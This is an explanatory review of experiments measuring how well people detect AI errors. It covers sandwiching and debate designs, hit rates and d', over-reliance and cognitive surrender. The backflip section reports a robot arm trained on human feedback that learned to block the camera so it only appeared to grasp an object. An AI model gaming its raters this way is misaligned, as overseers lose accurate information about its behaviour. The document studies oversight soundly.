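# How well people judge and oversee AI outputs: the experimental evidence

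## What these experiments measure and where they came from

Experiments on human oversight of AI test how well people judge what AI systems produce. A participant decides, with or without help, whether an AI system's answer or piece of code is sound. The experimenter already knows whether it is, so can count the errors the participant caught, the errors they missed and the good work they wrongly rejected. Psychologists ran studies of this kind on autopilots and alarm systems long before chatbots existed. AI safety researchers began running them around 2019, because developers use human judgements to train AI systems and rely on people to notice when those systems go wrong.

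A trial by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reported in *Confirmation bias*, shows how such an experiment works. They paid British freelancers to answer 48 hard questions over several weeks, a quarter of them on contract law. Of the 116 participants, only 10 reported any professional experience of law. A typical participant reads a contract-law question with two possible answers, A and B, and moves a slider to show how likely each one seems, with 50–50 meaning that they have no idea. They then click to see the answer and written reasoning from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The experimenters warn participants that the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The participant adjusts the slider, searches the web for about twenty minutes, and then sets the slider a final time. They may not use chatbots, and their screen is recorded throughout. The experimenters count the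 question as right if the participant's final setting gives the correct answer a probability above 50%.

Nearly every experiment in this field has the same five parts. The overseer is the person who judges, a freelancer in the trial by Recchia and colleagues. The AI output is what the overseer judges. In that trial it was GPT-4's answer and reasoning, but it can also be a conversation or a log of actions that an AI agent took on a computer. The ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows and the overseer does not. Recchia and colleagues took their contract-law questions from a bar-exam guide, cut each to one right and one wrong option, reworded it so that a web search would not find the original, and had specialists confirm the answer. The aid is whatever the overseer gets beyond the output itself. Everyone in the main trial could search the web, and half also received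 six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The verdict is the overseer's judgment. It was a probability in this trial, but in many others it is a yes or no, and it can also be a choice between two outputs. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for getting from output to verdict.

The experimenter also decides how often the AI is wrong. In this trial, GPT-4 answered nine of the twelve questions in each subject correctly, so a participant could have scored 75% by always agreeing with it, without judging any of its answers.

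### Training on human judgements

Mistakes in judging AI outputs do more damage when a developer trains a system on thousands of verdicts than when one user, such as a lawyer, trusts a bad answer. Human feedback training means training an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone having to write down what a backflip is. The robot begins by moving at random, and training then follows a repeated three-step cycle. First, a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. Next, a second program works out the scoring rule that best explains the person's choices so far. The robot then practises to raise its score under that rule. The cycle repeats with new clips, chosen where the program's prediction of the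 person's choice is least certain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

The weak point showed up in the same project, when a robot arm being trained to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The training process could not correct this, because its only information about grasping was the raters' opinion, and the scoring rule had captured quite accurately what they approved of. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. They were able to provide this aid because they had noticed the error themselves.

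Random slips, such as occasionally clicking the wrong clip, do much less harm because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. When most raters err in the same direction, the system learns the error as though it were part of the goal. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on these shared errors and traces them to limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, among other causes. Its example is a rater who has to approve computer code but cannot tell just from reading it whether it will run.

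Developers now also let AI models do much of the rating, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find such judgements at every stage, from choosing the training data to monitoring a system in use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that the move to AI raters weakens the hope that human ratings will keep systems behaving as intended. It also argues that ratings can serve as oversight only if somebody audits them against an independent measure of how good the oversight is. An experiment with a known answer is one of the few ways to get such a measure.

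### Scoring a verdict when nobody knows the answer

Oversight matters most for questions whose right answer nobody knows, but experimenters need a known answer to score a verdict. Irving and Askell observed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that developers who had a source of truth for a question would simply train on it. Without one, they cannot tell whether their oversight method reached the right result.

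Experimenters usually get around this problem by choosing overseers who know less than they do. Recchia and colleagues had laypeople oversee AI work in contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. Other experimenters hide part of the evidence, for instance by giving the AI a document that the overseer never sees. In each case the layperson stands in for a future expert overseeing an AI that knows more than any expert. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design called "sandwiching", because the AI's knowledge falls between that of a person who knows less and a person who knows more.

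It is unclear how well laypeople stand in for future experts. A freelancer puzzling over contract law can look up what lawyers have already settled, but a future expert may have nothing to look up. Some questions may not even have a clear answer. AISI's agenda assumes that someone could in theory know the quality of every output, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example that casts doubt on this. An overseer might have to judge how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a different model is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about that, and an overseer who gets it wrong could undermine every safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Nobody has yet established how much of the work of making AI safe consists of questions like this one, which experiments with an answer key leave out.

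Suitable test questions are also hard to find. For their comparison of human and AI judgement, Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty existing test sets and kept eight. They required answer keys to be at least 90% accurate and the AI model they used for screening to score below 70%, since there is little to oversee in a system that is nearly always right. Many test sets failed because the AI scored too high. As models improve, there will be fewer questions on which experts are sure of the answer and the AI is often wrong. Even the 90% threshold is a compromise, because it allows up to one in ten of the key's answers to be wrong, so experimenters may occasionally mark a correct overseer as wrong.

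### Three research traditions

Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, is the oldest of the three. It examines when operators rely on automation and what goes wrong when they rely on it badly. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard vocabulary. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator stops monitoring the machine or lets its output settle a decision that needed thought. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty over-relied on a navigation system that had failed, and let the ship drift off course for at least a day until it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, which Parasuraman and Riley blamed largely on false alarms. If a fault occurs on one day in a thousand, and an alarm designed to miss nothing also sounds on two ordinary days in every hundred, operators will hear about twenty false alarms for each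 real one, and some will soon stop listening. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for cases where managers and designers automate a job without considering the effect on the people left in it.

Psychologists and economists who study advice ask how far people move towards what an adviser tells them, and whether they move as far as the adviser's record deserves. In the standard experiment a participant makes an estimate, hears someone else's and then gives a final one. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

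weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. Recchia and colleagues used a similar measure, a slider that participants set before and after seeing GPT-4's answer. In the classic version, though, the adviser gives only a number, while a chatbot also argues for its answer. AISI takes up this difference in its agenda. People can often tell something about an expert's trustworthiness from tone or crispness of expression without being experts themselves, and AISI wants to know whether any comparable signal exists for AI.

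Scalable oversight is the youngest tradition and began in AI research. The term covers methods meant to let weaker overseers reliably supervise more capable AI systems, usually by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones that a person can be trusted with. Its researchers study which protocols yield correct verdicts. They also have to deal with a problem the older traditions seldom faced, because a system that learns from human ratings, unlike an autopilot, changes according to what people find convincing.

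The three have had less contact with one another than their subjects would suggest. Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers in human-computer interaction have long studied automation bias (taking a machine's output as correct and neglecting evidence against it) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), but that researchers on scalable oversight have rarely tested for either. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still describes cognitive science as having only a limited role in how developers build the most advanced systems.

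### Irving and Askell's proposal

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, had tried to bring the fields together seven years earlier. Their example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Debate works only if the most convincing argument is also truthful, which depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expected that a judge who can follow an argument would reach answers beyond his or her own ability, but that one with a strong prejudice might reward whichever debater appealed to it.

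In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed a psychology experiment that needed no AI. One person would argue honestly, another would lie, and a third would judge. The aim was to test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. An honest debater who beats a clumsy liar shows very little, because a more skilled liar might have won. Irving and Askell also listed nine requirements for a suitable task.

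| Requirement | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| The true answer is known | Otherwise nobody can tell whether the honest side won |
| False answers are plausible | An obvious truth wins however poor the judge |
| The debaters know more than the judge | If they do not, direct questions are enough |
| The full argument is too long for the debate | A debater who can write out a complete proof does not need an exchange |
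| The judge can check some facts | In a dispute over a coin toss that only the debaters saw, a judge can only guess |
| No tell-tale signs of lying | Tone of voice or a long pause may betray a person but not an AI |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters | There are many variants of debate to compare, and small samples cannot separate them |
| Known biases (optional) | Shows whether debate corrects a prejudice or feeds it |
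| Realistic subjects (ideally) | The results should carry over to science, ethics and other real uses |

They had tried two tasks informally. In one, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters draw rectangles and make claims about what is inside them, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only move that cannot be a lie. An honest player can force the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller patches until one pixel settles the dispute. The game meets most of the requirements on the list and supplies endless questions, but it resembles no real use of AI. A judge can also defeat its purpose by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which only the honest player can do easily. In the other task, two specialists in theoretical computer science debated in front of a lay judge. This was far more realistic,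 but in the first debate the judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater didn't find out in time to correct the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

Irving and Askell acknowledged that several of the requirements conflict. Questions with known answers tend to be too easy, while those with plausible false answers tend to be too hard to settle. Specialists know enough to debate an interesting subject but may be poor liars, and people who are good at both are scarce, which keeps samples small. Tests of prejudice tend to involve contentious subjects, where an agreed answer is hardest to find. Irving and Askell offered a partial remedy for this last conflict, taken from a field experiment in which economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés and varied only whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows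 which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference, so an experimenter can score whether it did. For the other conflicts, they suggested running many different experiments, each strong on some requirements, though this risks missing how the requirements interact.

AI systems now argue fluently, so experimenters seldom need people to play their part, but the list is still a useful check on a design. The contract-law trial meets most of it, since specialists had confirmed the answers, facts could be checked on the web, and written answers have no tone of voice. It is weak on "winning", because GPT-4 gave the answer it had arrived at and its wrong answers were honest mistakes. Fabien Roger, who in 2024 coined the term open consultancy for a set-up in which one AI adviser argues for the answer it has chosen, wanted developers to first train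 the adviser to be as persuasive as possible. Recchia and colleagues did not do this, and they agree that it would have made a harder test. A layperson who can cope with honest mistakes might still be misled by an adviser trained to convince people.

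## How the detection of AI errors is measured

Accuracy, the share of an overseer's verdicts that are correct, is misleading when errors are rare, because nearly all of the score comes from leaving sound outputs alone. In the contract-law trial, a participant who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75% without catching any errors. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same participant would score 95%. A more careful overseer who caught four in five errors but rejected one in ten sound outputs would score only about 90%, yet most patients would prefer to have that overseer check their medical records.

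Experimenters measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. Both are needed because an overseer can reach a hit rate of 100% by rejecting everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models were always shown the review that exposed the fault. Together they rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and this rose to 96% when each recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully the assistant had checked it.

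### Planting errors

Many experimenters plant the errors themselves. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this with an AI system they had built to rate teaching videos. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. Each expert first watched 12 videos and scored them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, the experts saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could change their own score. Dong and colleagues had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not say that they had altered any scores. After discarding false scores that nobody could fairly check from the video, they had 26 planted errors to compare with 80 AI scores that were within a point of the correct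 one.

Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert gave an agreement mark of 1 or 2. By that rule, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A hit rate therefore depends partly on how large the experimenter makes the planted errors.

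Planted errors are also hard to make. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a job-skills test in which candidates check an AI's draft. When the designers told the AI to state a falsehood, it refused, and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. They now let the AI write an honest draft and then use code to insert errors of kinds that are common in machine-written summaries, such as a claim that the source does not contain. They also favour placing true but surprising statements next to the errors, so that a candidate can't do well by objecting to whatever looks odd. If raters keep missing certain errors, a system can learn to make them, and planted errors may still differ from these.

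### Sensitivity and response bias

An overseer can raise the hit rate by getting better at telling good work from bad or just by objecting more often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate the two.

The theory assumes that each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how suspect it is. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspect than right ones, but the two kinds overlap. In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones, and the overseer flags everything beyond some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them. Both follow from the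 two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the overseer objects readily.

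For the experts who rated teaching videos, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28. That gives a d' of 1.13 and a c of 0.72, so they had some ability to spot a false score and leaned towards accepting what they saw. Under the model, with the same sensitivity but a neutral c of 0, they would have caught 71% of the errors and wrongly flagged 29% of the correct scores. At a c of −0.72, they would have caught 90% and wrongly flagged 56%. That hit rate is about twice the 44% they achieved, with no change in sensitivity, so a higher hit rate alone does not show that people have become better at telling false scores from correct ones.

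A positive c is not necessarily a fault. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the overseer should object only when their impression of an output is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where β is the number of right outputs divided by the number of wrong ones. With 80 correct scores and 26 planted errors, β is about 3.1. The experts' actual threshold was about 2.2, so they objected slightly more readily than was best for this ratio, although nobody had told them the ratio. In a hospital, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, the best threshold would be lower.

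If an overseer catches all five errors in a short test, the hit rate is 1 and its z is infinite, so d' cannot be calculated. The usual correction adds half an item to the hits and one item to the total, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. With so few errors, d' is still very rough, and Peh and colleagues recommend estimating it across several tests.

### When errors are rare

About a quarter of the scores in the comparison by Dong and colleagues were false. Many AI systems in use make mistakes far less often, so at the same hit and false-alarm rates, a much larger share of flags would be false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 100 is wrong and an overseer with the experts' rates checks 10,000 outputs. The overseer flags 44 of the 100 wrong outputs and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 44 of the 1,034 flags, about 4%, point to a real error, and 56 errors go unflagged.

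| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of flags that point to a real error | Overseer's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 in 106, as in the study | 59% | 79% | 75% |
| 5 in 100 | 19% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 90% | 99% |

The overseer is more accurate than someone who approves every output in the first row only. The overseer's sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) are the same in all three rows.

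The flags are still useful in the last row. Someone who rechecks only the flagged outputs will find an error in about one of every 23, compared with one in 100 when picking at random, but rechecking that many sound outputs for each error takes a lot of patience. For half of the flags to be correct at this error rate, with the hit rate still at 44%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to less than 0.5%, which means a d' of about 2.5. These figures also assume that people look just as carefully when errors are rare, which is doubtful when they have to watch a system for hours.

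### What a confidence rating adds

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how sure the overseer was, but the five-point agreement scale keeps some of that information. If Dong and colleagues had counted only a mark of 1 as an objection, they would have recorded fewer hits and fewer false alarms. If they had counted 3 as well, they would have recorded more of both. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off produces a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without requiring a choice of cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a lower agreement mark than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation.

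The experts' area was 0.77. *Represented but misread* (2026), a paper on how language models tell AI text from human text, uses a standard conversion, d' = √2 × z(area). For the experts it gives 1.04, close to the 1.13 from the single cut-off, so the bell-curve model seems to describe them reasonably well. One weakness of the study is that a single researcher settled the correct scores after reading the AI's comments. The experts' own first scores also agreed with one another only moderately. Dong and colleagues therefore recalculated the area with four other answer keys, built from the experts' first scores alone, and it stayed at 0.77 or 0.78.

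Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If an overseer is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. Measuring this requires people to state probabilities, as participants in the contract-law trial did with sliders. The planted-error test in *EduPanel* measures how well experts ranked good scores above bad ones. It doesn't measure calibration, despite the paper's subtitle mentioning "Human Trust Calibration", because the experts gave agreement marks out of 5 rather than probabilities.

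An overseer can have either calibration or sensitivity without the other. Someone who calls every output of a 99% reliable system 99% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. Another overseer may rank outputs well but be far too sure of each verdict. In the example with 1 error in 100, a flagged output has on average only a 4% chance of being wrong. An overseer who felt 80% sure of every flag would have the same d' as one who knew this, but would give much worse advice about whether to scrap the work or check it again.

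### How much experts catch

Peer review gives a rough idea of how well specialists detect errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarises controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the flaws that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts. In one of the largest trials, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found on average 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference in this trial. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

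These figures look worse than the 44% for teaching videos, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The journal reviewers had to find the flaws in a whole manuscript unprompted, while the experts in Taiwan had to say whether they agreed with one score at a time. Many people who oversee AI in practice have a task closer to the reviewers', such as checking a long report or a large change to a program.

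AI reviewers now do considerably better on inserted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions, made by deleting something from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors by raising more complaints. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems on papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The three strongest caught 57% to 73% of even the subtlest errors, while two open models tuned for reviewing caught under 3% of errors overall. Most systems, like the experts in Taiwan, did better on more blatant errors.

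There is little evidence that experts catch more AI errors than laypeople. DHInsights, a health-technology site, reported on experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors judged a treatment after an AI had classified patients by how sensitive they were to it. In one experiment, patients healed equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors still credited it with some effect, much as lay subjects had in an earlier study by the same team. Because the two groups took part in separate studies, small differences between them could easily have gone unnoticed.

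Expertise also has to be in the relevant subject. In one of the videos that Dong and colleagues used, the narrator places the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge. The AI caught the mistake. Familiarity with AI may also help. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people tried to tell chatbot answers from human ones, and frequent chatbot users had higher sensitivity in only one of the two tasks. However, someone can recognise AI writing without knowing whether it is true.

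There is even less evidence on mathematical proofs, for which Gusev and Bernal Neira found few measurements comparable to the peer-review trials. They mention a widely used 2010 result in quantum information theory whose proof turned out to have a gap thirteen years later. Such cases show that specialists can miss an error for a long time, but they can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because nobody knows how many other faulty proofs are still in circulation.

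### Noticing an error and correcting it

Langer and colleagues count oversight as effective only if overseers both detect errors reliably and intervene effectively. An experiment may measure either step alone or fail to separate the two.

In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts changed their own score 21% of the time after seeing a planted false score, compared with 17% after seeing a correct one. They conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. That is true, but it was not necessarily a failure, because an expert who rejects a false score has no reason to change their own, although inaction is more dangerous when the AI's output takes effect unless somebody objects. The more worrying result is that 17% of the changes made after a planted false score moved towards it.

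*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's answers, already graded 5 out of 10, and asked what grade the work deserved. The 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of five elements correct, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one correct, which deserved a 2. A checklist showed them which elements were correct. The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told that a colleague or an AI had given the grade. They measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the one the work deserved, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged scored 3.

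When the grade was too harsh, the remaining distance averaged 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label. Even with the checklist, teachers removed only about half of the error on average. The raw difference between the labels is 14%. Goulas and colleagues report 22%, based on a regression that controls for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics and estimates the difference at 0.30 points. When the grade was too lenient, the average distance was larger, at 1.94 under the human label and 1.82 under the AI label. The difference between the labels was not statistically significant in this case, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

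Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that a harsh AI is competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human colleague. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the most likely to let a harsh AI grade stand. In the published paper, Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the margins of error for some groups overlap.

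The experiment measures correction, meaning how much of an error remains after a person has reviewed it. It cannot provide d' (sensitivity) or c (response bias), because the teachers never saw a correct grade and so could not raise a false alarm. The work and the checklist were the same under both labels, so the AI label probably changed the teachers' response bias, making them less willing to overrule a harsh grade they could see was wrong. But a teacher who trusted the AI might also have skimmed the checklist and missed the error, which would be a loss of sensitivity. Including some correctly graded work would have helped distinguish these explanations, because if the label only made teachers more accepting, they would also have changed fewer of the correct grades.

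## Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers separate trust in an AI system from reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something else, and experimenters usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines as whether people act on the advice they get. The two do not always match. On average, the Greek teachers rated the AI below a human colleague but corrected its harsh grades less than the colleague's.

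Stated trust predicts behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.43, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right times, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they do. Experimenters have to compare what people do when the AI is right with what they do when it is wrong.

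### Own answer, advice, final answer

In 20 of those 22 experiments, participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's answer, as in the standard experiment on advice. Without the first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether someone gave in to the AI or had already made the same mistake. But answering first may also change the behaviour being measured, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it more than they would if they had seen the AI's answer first.

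Two of the usual measures require only the person's final answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts, which is 100% minus the hit rate. The under-reliance rate is the share of right AI answers that the person rejects, which is the same as the false-alarm rate. The weight of advice also requires the person's first answer. It measures only how much the advice influences the person, so fully adopting a terrible estimate scores the same as fully adopting a perfect one.

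In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take account of who was right at the start. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was first right and the AI wrong

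Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 75 of them. The person never changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Number of questions | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |
| All questions | | 100 | 72 |

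Relative AI reliance is 28 out of 35, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The person rejected 7 of the AI's 75 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 9%. They accepted 21 of its 25 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 84%.

On 15 of the 21 questions counted in that 84%, the person had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because nothing shows that the AI influenced the person. Leaving them out may understate the AI's influence, since people who find that it agrees with them may stop looking for mistakes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less.

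The two relative measures should be read together, because anything that makes people more willing to accept AI answers tends to raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Participants may simply have become more willing to agree with the AI, which would change their response bias but not their sensitivity.

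### When deferring is reasonable

The person in the table raised their score from 50 to 72 with the AI's help, but would have scored 75 by copying the AI's answers. They lost those 3 points on the 11 questions where they overruled the AI, getting 4 right and 7 wrong.

The person and the AI disagreed on 45 questions, of which the AI got 35 right and the person got 10 right. The person kept their own answer on 40% of the questions they had right and 20% of those the AI had right. They were therefore twice as likely to hold out when they were right, but because the AI was right more often, they held out correctly on only 4 questions and wrongly on 7. To gain by overruling the AI, they would have needed to hold out at more than 3.5 times the rate when it was wrong as when it was right. If the AI had been right in only half of their disagreements, holding out at the same rates would have made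 them more accurate than always accepting its answer.

Someone who always deferred would have an over-reliance rate of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero, but would score higher than this person. Over-reliance, as experimenters count it, is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning. Participants have to decide without the experimenter's knowledge of which answers are wrong. Whether deferring was reasonable depends on how often they could expect the AI to be right when it disagreed with them, how serious a mistake would be, and how long checking would take.

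How much reliance is appropriate also depends on the person's task. Copying a system that is right 75% of the time is sensible for someone who needs answers and cannot do better. A rater who approves everything the same system produces is right just as often, but doesn't show the developer which answers to fix.

### Cognitive surrender

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) propose a broader idea, cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, in which the person remains in charge of the reasoning.

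Shaw and Nave tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

The survey showed a chatbot based on GPT-4o next to each puzzle, and participants could use it as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, Shaw and Nave randomly gave it hidden instructions to supply either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification either way. It behaved normally on any other subject. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw defended this set-up over simply printing an "AI-generated answer" beside the question,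 because it lets researchers see whether people consult the AI and what they ask it.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. The rest opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and faulty ones 80% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give faulty ones. A time limit in the second experiment lowered scores, and payment with feedback in the third raised them, but people in both still scored much higher on puzzles with correct advice than on those with faulty advice.

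Participants could partly tell good advice from bad, since they overruled 20% of the faulty answers and 7% of the correct ones. If overruling counts as an objection, d' (sensitivity) is about 0.6 and c (response bias) is about 1.1, which means they leaned heavily towards accepting the advice. People overrule faulty advice more often in other tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 38% when it came with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

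The 80% adoption rate overstates the chatbot's harm, because the planted answer was one that tempts people anyway, and 54% of answers were wrong with no chatbot present. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants to answer before using the chatbot, so they cannot tell which ones it misled. Comparing the groups gives a better idea of the harm. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, including cases where participants did not open the chat. If it affected only the cases where they did, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On that assumption, participants would have been right without the chatbot in about a third of the cases where they adopted its wrong answer.

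The chatbot also did more good than harm overall, even though it was wrong about half the time. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points, and participants with the chatbot scored about 51% on average, five points more than those without it. Any chatbot that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles would have helped them if they had relied on its advice to the same extent. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be reasonable, and even optimal where the system is statistically better than the person. But they make an assumption about participants' thinking when they count every adoption of a wrong answer as surrender, including cases where someone read the justification carefully and found it convincing.

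The effect on confidence is harder to defend as a sensible use of advice. Participants with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more faulty answers. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after each puzzle and found people about as confident after faulty advice as after correct advice. People were still right more often when they felt surer. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a study led by Daniela Fernandes, in which 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. They believed they had answered about 17 correctly, but the true average was about 13.

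### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Overseers who cannot judge an answer can say so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and it was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

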